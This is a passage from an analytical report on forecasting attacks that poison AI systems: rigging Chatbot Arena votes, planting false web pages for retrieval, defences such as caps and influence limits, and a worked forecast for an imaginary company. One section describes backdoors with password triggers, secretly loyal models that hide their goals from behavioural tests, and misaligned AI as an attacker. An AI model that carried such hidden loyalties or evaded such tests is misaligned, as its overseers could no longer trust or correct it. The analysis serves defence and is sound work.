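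*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, despite the anonymity that is supposed to prevent rigging. The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the site's past votes. Because the site picks models roughly at random, the attacker had to submit many questions for each useful vote. The last column shows the cost if the site refused repeated questions, which the researchers estimate would add about $2.20 per question.

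| Change in rank | Votes cast | Questions submitted | Cost at $2.20 a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | $39,600 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,200 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $52,800 |

Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, so $440 is a lower limit on the real cost.

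Min and colleagues found a more efficient attack. All the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the one the attacker wants to promote. In their simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and a longer campaign raised one model by 15 places. At $2.20 each, 500 votes would cost $1,100, although this attacker has to recognise every model on the site and might pay more per question.

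If an attempt to take first place costs $99,000 and has even odds of success, first place must be worth about $200,000 for the attempt to break even, before any penalty. It could easily be worth that to a company looking for investors. However, only a few dozen companies have models on the site, and exposure would badly embarrass most of them. The pressure should therefore come from a few well-funded attempts, or from employees and fans acting alone. Betting on which model will lead would also give anonymous strangers a motive, as betting did at the Paris weather station.

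In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. That is mildly reassuring, but a careful attacker would have tried to avoid detection by voting like everyone else on models other than the target, and the site has a reputation to protect.

### Why so few attacks on private feedback are known

An attacker on a leaderboard can see whether the rank has changed and stop paying if it hasn't. Somebody who votes on a chatbot's answers can't see any effect until the next update, and may not be able to interpret the results even then. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many changes. Suppose a seller hoped to raise the share of answers that recommend a product from 10 to 13 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,800 answers from each version, and the seller still wouldn't know whether the votes had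 caused it.

Attackers also gain little from manipulating votes compared with other routes. The seller in the earlier example could plant one comment for $5 and see within days whether AI search tools repeated it. An attacker's votes would have to be sampled for training, outweigh those of honest users and change what the model says in its own words. Hillel and colleagues' attack was weakest at that last step. Vandals also get no audience, because votes are private.

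Some attacks could go unreported, because only the company can see the votes and it gains nothing from announcing that some were false. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they give no count, and they may mostly mean people who reward unsafe answers because they like them. They left such examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to limit the damage.

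Low payoff and poor visibility are probably the main reasons for the lack of known cases, since they would keep most sellers and fraudsters away even if every company published its records. But they might not deter an intelligence agency, which could wait years for a result. Attacks on reviews and Wikipedia produced a visible trade, so a forecaster could look for advertisements offering votes on chatbot answers. If they appeared, companies' failure to publish their records would become a much better explanation for the lack of known cases.

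Faster training would also weaken the explanation. Cursor collects data and releases a new version of Tab every 1.5 to 2 hours, so a persistent attacker could try an attack in the morning and look for its effect in the afternoon.

### Caps, logins and random sampling

A cap limits how many votes from one account can count, so the attacker needs more accounts. The study of voting-based leaderboards gives the total cost as

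(questions ÷ cap, rounded up) × cost of an account + questions × cost per question + cost of recognising the model

With a cap of 100 questions per account, the 45,000 needed to move from second place to first would take 450 accounts. These would add only $450 to the attacker's bill at $1 each, but $9,000 at $20 each. A cap's effectiveness therefore depends on the price of a new account, and a cap would have done little against the millions of invented names in the net neutrality consultation.

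Caps affect honest users too. The study suggests the median number of questions per user as a possible cap, which would restrict the more active half of honest users, probably including many of the best informed. Requiring a login makes accounts harder to get, but some people will stay away or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. Requiring payment before people can vote, as some review sites require a purchase, would exclude everyone who uses the free version.

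A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. The leaderboard researchers set their test so that about one honest user in 100 would fail it by chance. Attackers passed easily by following the published rankings when they voted on other models. The researchers could catch these attackers by publishing slightly false ratings and checking whose votes matched those ratings, but that would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

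If a company trains on a random 1 per cent of votes, it cuts the number of poisoned votes by 99 per cent but leaves their share the same. This helps only if Hillel and colleagues are right that the number matters more than the share. Sampling also makes the random error in the honest signal ten times as large, which hardly matters for common questions but could obscure the preferences of speakers of a small language.

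Asking for ratings at random is a stronger defence, because attackers can't choose which answers they rate. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating in one conversation in 1,000 and ignores all other votes. An attacker who needs 200 ratings on a subject would have to hold about 200,000 conversations about it. But random requests occasionally interrupt honest users, and a person with a serious complaint usually can't register it by voting.

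### Influence that raters have to earn

A fixed cap treats a reliable contributor and a new account alike. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe an algorithm that gives people more influence as they prove useful. They designed it for sites that recommend things such as films. Each time somebody rates a film, the system records how far that moved its prediction of another user's rating. When that user later rates the film, the system can calculate whether the first rating made the prediction better or worse.

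The algorithm then limits the harm each rater's next rating can do. The limit is the rater's total past contribution plus a small starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. An attacker can gain influence by rating honestly and then use it to lie, but n accounts together can never do more than c in net damage. Raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

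This loses some information from new honest raters, because the system partly ignores them until they have a record. The loss from each rater grows with log(n/c). With c equal to 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami also proved that no system can avoid a loss of this order, because a well-informed newcomer looks much like a lucky guesser at first. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, a system that resists them all has to ignore every rater.

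The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker might still use one rating to distort how the system interprets later ones. A chatbot also lacks the later check that the algorithm depends on, because the next user who asks a similar question may not know the right answer either. A company could compare users' votes with those of its own experts, but honest people with unusual tastes would lose influence. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* tries to avoid this with a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their preferences conflict. However, the protocol is meant for users who deal repeatedly with one another, and people rating a chatbot do not.

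### Paying people who have a stake in the answer

The last approach changes the attacker's payoff rather than their influence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Ordinary rules for paying forecasters reward accuracy and ignore such interests, so the forecaster may still gain by exaggerating the chance of rain.

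Suppose the forecaster gets $200 if the mayor chooses the hall. The mayor can remove the temptation by paying $200 when the forecast leads to the park and nothing when it leads to the hall, so that the forecaster receives $200 either way. Adding an ordinary reward for accuracy then gives the forecaster a reason to tell the truth. Boutilier proved that a payment rule makes honesty the best choice only if it consists of a standard accuracy payment minus whatever the expert gains from the decision.

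Under this rule, the decision-maker may have to pay experts as much as the largest difference the decision could make to them to be sure they take part voluntarily. An employer that can require a forecast may pay less. The decision-maker also has to know the expert's stake in the decision. If an estimate of that stake could be off by up to $100, the expert may gain up to $200 by lying. The limit falls to $100 if the decision-maker sets all the estimates in a consistent way, such as always using the lowest plausible figure. Such lies mostly affect close decisions, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse.

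A mistaken estimate can even corrupt an honest expert. If the forecaster has no connection to the hall, a $200 payment for choosing the park gives them a reason to predict sunshine.

The rule therefore won't work for anonymous votes on a chatbot. The company doesn't know who stands to gain, can't usually check the answer later, and would attract people who claim an interest in order to get paid. The rule is better suited to a small panel of identified experts. Boutilier also suggests choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision-maker's, which is cheaper than paying them to ignore large ones. But a company that relied on such a panel would lose the views of everyday users. Han and colleagues used hearts because trained annotators' judgements may not reflect what those users want.

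## How to build a forecast and check it

Alder, an imaginary company, runs a chatbot that has 100 million weekly users and searches the web before giving advice. In December 2026, Alder wants to know how many people will try over the next two years to poison the pages its chatbot reads. This forecast covers only retrieval. Pretraining data and user votes would each need a separate forecast because they attract different attackers.

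Alder counts campaigns rather than posts, because a count of posts would mostly measure how many scripts spammers run. A campaign is all the false or slanted text that one organiser posts in a calendar year to change AI answers about one company, product or claim. Alder looks for campaigns on a fixed list of the 1,000 sites its chatbot retrieves most often, and includes posts that moderators have deleted.

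Few of the organisers will target Alder specifically. A fake recommendation on Reddit can reach any AI system that reads Reddit, so what organisers gain depends on the size of the whole market for AI advice. Alder could lose half its users and still face more campaigns if its rivals grew.

### Who stands to gain

Sellers who pose as customers are probably the largest group, and ad spending gives a rough idea of what AI recommendations are worth to them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that tens of thousands of businesses were buying ads in ChatGPT, at a combined rate of $1 billion a year. A business presumably expects an ad to earn at least its price. OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, so a business can't openly buy a recommendation in an answer.

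If there are 50,000 advertisers and their spending follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, about 11,000 of them would spend more than $8,000 a year.

That is also the entry threshold if a campaign costs $1,000, has a 25 per cent chance of working, and carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure that would cost the seller $20,000:

($1,000 + 0.05 × $20,000) / 0.25 = $8,000

If one in ten of the 11,000 businesses is willing to cheat, Alder should expect about 1,100 campaigns a year from sellers.

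Fraudsters who post false support numbers have little reason to fear punishment. If impersonating one brand costs $500 a year and a quarter of these campaigns work, a successful campaign must bring in $2,000 for the fraud to break even, and a single victim can lose more than that. *Dark Sourcery* reports active attacks on 374 brands. If as many went undetected, there are about 750 campaigns.

Governments and other political clients have much higher thresholds. The Hanover Institute's campaign reportedly cost $100,000, which implies a threshold of $400,000 at the same odds of success. Journalists have exposed only a few such campaigns, often through leaks or legal filings, so Alder guesses that there are 30. Alder also guesses that pranksters and people hostile to AI, whose thresholds are close to zero, run 100 campaigns a year.

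### Choosing a comparison case

Open review sites are the best comparison for the sellers. On both review sites and forums, posting is free and anonymous, one business gets most of the gain from a false recommendation, and nobody earns money by correcting it. Amazon is less suitable because its reviewers usually have to buy the product. Wikipedia is as open as a forum, but its volunteers reverse most bad edits within minutes. Prediction markets are also less suitable because they pay people to correct errors.

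In Mayzlin and colleagues' hotel study, the hotels with the strongest motives to fake reviews had roughly seven extra positive reviews out of 120, which suggests a false share of about 6 per cent. If people post 500,000 recommendations a year on Alder's listed sites, 30,000 would be false at that rate. At 20 posts per campaign, that makes 1,500 campaigns.

This is close to the 1,100 from the advertising figures, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because both calculations rely on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Alder starts from 1,300. The total for 2026 is 2,180 campaigns: 1,300 by sellers, 750 by fraudsters, 30 by political clients and 100 by jokers and opponents of AI.

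Political clients would account for about 1 per cent of the campaigns but nearly two-thirds of the spending. Their 30 campaigns, at $100,000 each, would cost $3 million, while sellers would spend $1.3 million and fraudsters less than $400,000.

### How fast AI influence is growing

Measures of AI's influence give very different growth rates. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*, and more than a billion a year later. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in a year. Businesses' use of Google's models through their own software more than quadrupled in the same year, but much of that probably doesn't involve advice.

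Purchases are closer to what sellers care about. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that 91 per cent more people clicked through from AI services to American shops than on the same day in 2025. These visitors brought in 103 per cent more revenue per visit than other visitors, up from 35 per cent more the year before. If revenue per visit from other visitors held steady, AI services sent these shops about 2.9 times as much revenue as in 2025.

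Orders that AI agents place themselves are growing much faster, but from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many on its network as in the previous peak season. Shopify said agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, though *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is 0.05 per cent of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days in 2025.

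Salesforce uses a much broader category. It forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide during the same week, up only 13 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额3570亿美元* (2026). That is a fifth of all online sales that week, so the category must include far more than orders placed by agents.

| Measure | Growth factor over one year |
|---|---|
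| Online sales that AI influences (Salesforce's forecast) | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 1.4 |
| Gemini app's monthly users | 1.5 |
| Clicks from AI services to US shops | 1.9 |
| US spending on AI search ads (forecast) | 2.0 |
| Revenue from those clicks, by the calculation above | 2.9 |
| Sales by AI agents on Shopify | 3.3 |
| Orders by AI agents on Forter's network | 197 |

The advertising forecast, from EMARKETER's *The GEO Playbook* (2026), is that spending will double from $1.04 billion in 2025. No similar series exists for spending on visibility within AI answers. Digiday reported in March 2026 that 55 per cent of 205 American marketers surveyed had a budget for such visibility. Most of this money pays for honest work such as clearer websites, but the budgets show that many businesses already think an AI recommendation is worth paying for.

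Alder assumes that influence will double by 2028, or grow by about 41 per cent a year. This is roughly how fast ChatGPT's users have been increasing, but slower than the growth in clicks to shops. Those clicks grew almost fifteenfold over two years, according to Adobe, but only 1.9-fold in the second year, which implies about 7.7-fold growth in the first. This slowdown is a reason for caution about the clicks. OpenAI also grew more slowly than it had hoped. It wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that goal about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Nearly all these figures come from companies that benefit when AI looks popular.

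AI features seem to be adding to ordinary search rather than replacing it. More than a billion people a month use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that it increases total searches. By the third quarter, searches were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). An attacker whose page ranks well can therefore still profit from ordinary searches and doesn't depend on AI answers alone to cover the cost.

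### Three cases for 2028

The table marks each input as measured, borrowed from a comparison case or experiment, or guessed.

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on ChatGPT ads | $1 billion a year | Measured |
| Number of advertisers | 50,000 | Guessed from "tens of thousands" |
| Pareto exponent of their spending | 1 | Guessed |
| Cost of a seller's campaign | $1,000 | Guessed |
| Seller's chance of exposure | 5% | Guessed |
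| Seller's loss if exposed | $20,000 | Borrowed from New York's fines for fake reviews |
| Chance that a campaign works | 25% | Borrowed from tests on deep-research agents |
| Sellers willing to cheat | 1 in 10 | Guessed |
| False share of recommendations | 6% | Borrowed from hotel reviews |
| Recommendations on the listed sites | 500,000 a year | Guessed, though Alder could count them |
| Posts per seller's campaign | 20 | Guessed |
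| Brands found under attack by fraudsters | 374 | Measured |
| Brands the researchers missed | 376 | Guessed |
| Cost of impersonating one brand | $500 a year | Guessed |
| Cost of a political campaign | $100,000 | Measured, from one press report |
| Political campaigns | 30 | Guessed |
| Campaigns by jokers and opponents of AI | 100 | Guessed |
| Growth in AI influence by 2028 | 2 times | Guessed from measured yearly growth |
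| Response to a doubling of influence | 2 times as many attackers | Borrowed from the historical cases |

Twelve of the 19 inputs are guesses. The central response of two comes from a historical range of one to five, and the Pareto calculation also gives two for an exponent of 1.

| Campaigns in a year | 2026 | 2028: influence doubles | 2028: attacks also cost half as much | 2028: detection cancels both |
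|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 1,300 | 2,600 | 3,470 | 1,300 |
| Fraudsters | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Political clients | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jokers and opponents of AI | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 2,180 | 4,260 | 6,730 | 2,310 |

If influence doubles and costs stay the same, the number of sellers and fraudsters doubles. Alder assumes that the number of political campaigns also doubles, but that jokers and opponents of AI carry on as before because they don't profit from AI's influence.

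AI tools that halve the cost of writing lower a seller's threshold for attacking only from $8,000 to $6,000, because half of the seller's expected cost comes from the fear of exposure, which the tools don't reduce. Fraudsters don't have that fear, so their threshold falls by half. Political clients have fixed budgets and would probably buy more text rather than start more campaigns. Alder guesses that easier tools would double the number of jokers and opponents.

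Cheaper attacks would also make the number of campaigns a poor measure of effort, because sellers would run 2.7 times as many as in 2026 but spend only a third more on them.

Detection would have to improve a great deal to cancel both changes. Since the sellers' payoffs have doubled, their threshold has to double to $16,000. If better detection raises their chance of exposure from 5 to 10 per cent, their chance of success still has to fall from 25 to about 16 per cent. For fraudsters, who don't mind exposure, the chance of success has to fall to about 6 per cent. A filter that let through 16 per cent of each group's campaigns would keep the number of sellers at 1,300, but the number of fraudsters would still rise from 750 to about 1,900. Alder would therefore need a separate defence against false phone numbers, such as checking each one against the company's own website.

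### Stating the range

Alder uses the 4,260 campaigns from the case where only influence doubles as its central estimate for 2028, rounded to 4,300. The starting level could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, mainly because nobody knows how many sellers are willing to cheat. The growth could be wrong by a factor of two, which covers all three cases and most of the historical range. If these are 80 per cent ranges and the two errors are independent, they combine to

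e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.7

Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 3.7 gives an 80 per cent range of about 1,200 to 16,000 campaigns.

A range this wide doesn't help much in deciding how many investigators to hire. The growth forecast is more useful. Alder expects about twice as many campaigns in 2028 as in 2026, with an 80 per cent range from no growth to a fourfold rise. If Alder counts both years in the same way, a mistake in the starting level affects both counts equally and cancels out in the ratio.

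### Rare attackers with very large payoffs

A few attackers could matter more than all the sellers and fraudsters combined. They would mostly target training data rather than the pages a chatbot retrieves, and their interest doesn't grow with the number of shoppers who use AI, so the earlier multiplication doesn't account for them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, identifies three kinds of attacker: a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, an employee of the AI company, and an AI system that has itself become misaligned. It focuses mainly on secret loyalties, where a model works towards a hidden goal such as advancing one person's interests. The model might do this all the time or only after it sees a password. An attacker could also plant a password that removes the model's safety restrictions,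 which an insider could then use to corrupt later models.

Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A company would then rely on its models to build their successors, and a secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on to all of them. In early 2026, Forethought believed behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models got better at hiding secrets.

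A rough calculation shows how rare attacks can dominate the expected damage. Suppose that 20 people or groups have the motive and access to attempt a catastrophic attack on Alder, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of trying in any year. That makes 0.8 expected attempts over two years. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and a success does $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $800 million. Alder expects about 7,300 ordinary campaigns over the same period, which would do $73 million of damage at $10,000 each. Catastrophic attacks would therefore account for about one attempt in 9,000 but more than nine-tenths of the expected damage.

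All these inputs are guesses. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the expected damage from rare and ordinary attackers would be about the same. Even then, a forecast that reported only the number of attempts would leave out half the problem.

Hershkovitz thinks a broader range of attackers might do serious damage, including criminals, corporate competitors and people with few resources. He argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than conventional hacking. His argument is convincing for placing false text where an AI system might read it, but less convincing for giving a model a secret loyalty, which requires far more control over what the model learns than a stranger with a forum account has. He also warns that poisoning can lie dormant until a crisis or a particular trigger, so several years without a visible attack are little reassurance.

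The protections in place affect both the risk and the route an attacker would choose. Forethought recommends that companies prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audit each trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. It suspected that the leading companies were doing only the audits. If so, a dishonest employee might swap in an unaudited model instead of attempting poisoning, because swapping would be easier. A company that prevented swaps without recording its training data could therefore see more poisoning attempts, even though it had become safer overall.

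Alder should make its forecast for these attackers conditional on whether AI can do expert-level AI research and whether Alder records its training data. Both could change within the two years, and neither would change gradually with the number of users.

### Better detection can look like more attacks

Suppose that Alder's staff detect 100 campaigns on one large forum in 2026 and 300 in 2028. It would be natural to report that attacks had tripled. But if better software raised the detection rate from 20 to 40 per cent, the true number rose by only half:

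100 / 0.20 = 500 campaigns in 2026

300 / 0.40 = 750 campaigns in 2028

The actual number of attacks would not have increased if the detection rate in 2028 had been 60 per cent, and it would have tripled if detection had not improved.

Alder can estimate its detection rate by inserting made-up campaigns into private copies of web pages and counting how many its staff find. It needs to insert many of them to get a precise estimate. If staff find 20 out of 50, the detection rate could plausibly be between 26 and 54 per cent, so the true number of campaigns in 2028 could be between about 560 and 1,140. If they find 200 out of 500, the range for the true number narrows to about 680 to 840.

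These tests are also biased, because Alder's staff will tend to invent campaigns like those they have already caught, which their software is good at finding. The tests will make detection look better than it is, so the estimated number of attacks will be too low. Alder could reduce this problem by hiring outsiders to design the test campaigns without seeing its detection methods.

### Attackers can move elsewhere

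A fall in poisoning attempts on one site may only mean that attackers have moved to another. The trade site Search Engine Land reported in August 2026 that Reddit's citations in ChatGPT's search feature had fallen by 86 per cent in four days. Sellers who check their results would have had good reason to try video sites or smaller forums instead.

Suppose that campaigns on a popular forum fall from 1,000 to 300 after such a change, while those on other sites rise from 200 to 700. A company that monitored only the forum would report a 70 per cent fall, although the total fell only from 1,200 to 1,000. Alder should therefore check a small random sample of pages outside its fixed list every few months. It also needs to watch for attackers who switch from posting text to buying votes on chatbot answers, which no survey of web pages would detect.

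### More attempts can do less harm

If 1,000 campaigns each have a 20 per cent chance of success and each success costs users $5,000, the total harm is $1 million. If the number of campaigns doubles but only 5 per cent succeed, the harm falls to $500,000. Someone who judged Alder's security team by the number of attempts would conclude that it had failed, even though the harm had halved.

The mix of attackers also matters, because a hundred jokes about a steakhouse might cost users less than one false phone number for a bank. Alder should therefore publish separate figures for the number of campaigns, the share that changed an answer, and the estimated loss to users. The loss is the hardest to measure, because most people who follow bad advice from a chatbot never find out where the advice came from.

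### What to track

Some changes would be a reason to revise the forecast before 2028.

| Indicator | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Revenue that AI services send to shops more than doubles in a year | Raise the sellers' payoff |
| Firms that sell fake recommendations halve their prices | Use the case with cheaper attacks |
| User-written pages lose most of their share of Alder's citations | Lower the payoff on those pages and look for attackers elsewhere |
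| Alder's detection rate changes by ten percentage points | Recalculate every earlier count |
| Most new false posts come from established accounts | Raise the share of people willing to cheat |
| A betting site starts to settle bets on what a chatbot answers | Add bettors as a new group |
| AI systems reach expert level in AI research | Switch to the other forecast for rare attackers |

The prices are especially useful because they don't depend on Alder's ability to detect attacks. They also tend to change before the attacks do, since a seller has to offer a service before anyone can buy it. But a firm's advertised price may be for honest marketing, so Alder would have to ask what the customer gets.

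### Scoring the forecast

Alder should decide how to score the forecast before 2027 begins and ask an outside auditor to count the campaigns. Otherwise, the company would have a reason to adjust the definition of a campaign until the result looked good.

The interval score suits a forecast in the form of a range. For an 80 per cent range from L to U and a true number x, the score on a logarithmic scale is

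ln(U / L) + 10 × ln(L / x) if x is below L

ln(U / L) + 10 × ln(x / U) if x is above U

and simply ln(U / L) if x falls inside the range. Lower scores are better. A narrow range earns a better score when it is right, but a miss costs ten times the logarithm of the error. The factor of ten is 2 divided by the 20 per cent chance that the number falls outside the range. With this factor, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the range they really believe, with a 10 per cent chance of a miss on each side.

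Alder's range of 1,200 to 16,000 would score 2.6 if the true number were 5,000, and 8.9 if it were 30,000. Those scores are useful mainly in comparison with a rival forecast's. The simplest rival is a forecast of no change from 2026, with a margin of error of a factor of three, giving a range of 730 to 6,540. It would score 2.2 if there were 5,000 campaigns, slightly better than Alder's forecast, because its range is narrower. If there were 8,000, it would score 4.2, while Alder's would still score 2.6. If Alder's forecasts don't beat this rival over several years and channels, its work on payoffs and thresholds isn't improving them.

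The auditor can only estimate the true number, and the estimate depends on the detection rate. If the estimate is 4,000 to 9,000, the auditor should calculate the score for several numbers in that range and average the scores. The growth forecast needs a separate score, because Alder could be right about growth and badly wrong about the starting level.

Rare attacks need a different method. An undiscovered attempt can't count for or against a forecast, so Alder should predict something observable, such as a company or government confirming by the end of 2028 that an insider or a state had planted a hidden goal in a released model. If Alder gives this a 5 per cent chance, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, would be 0.0025 if no confirmation came and about 0.9 if one did. A low score would be weak evidence that the forecast was good, because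 a forecast of 1 per cent would have scored slightly better even if it was much further from the true probability.
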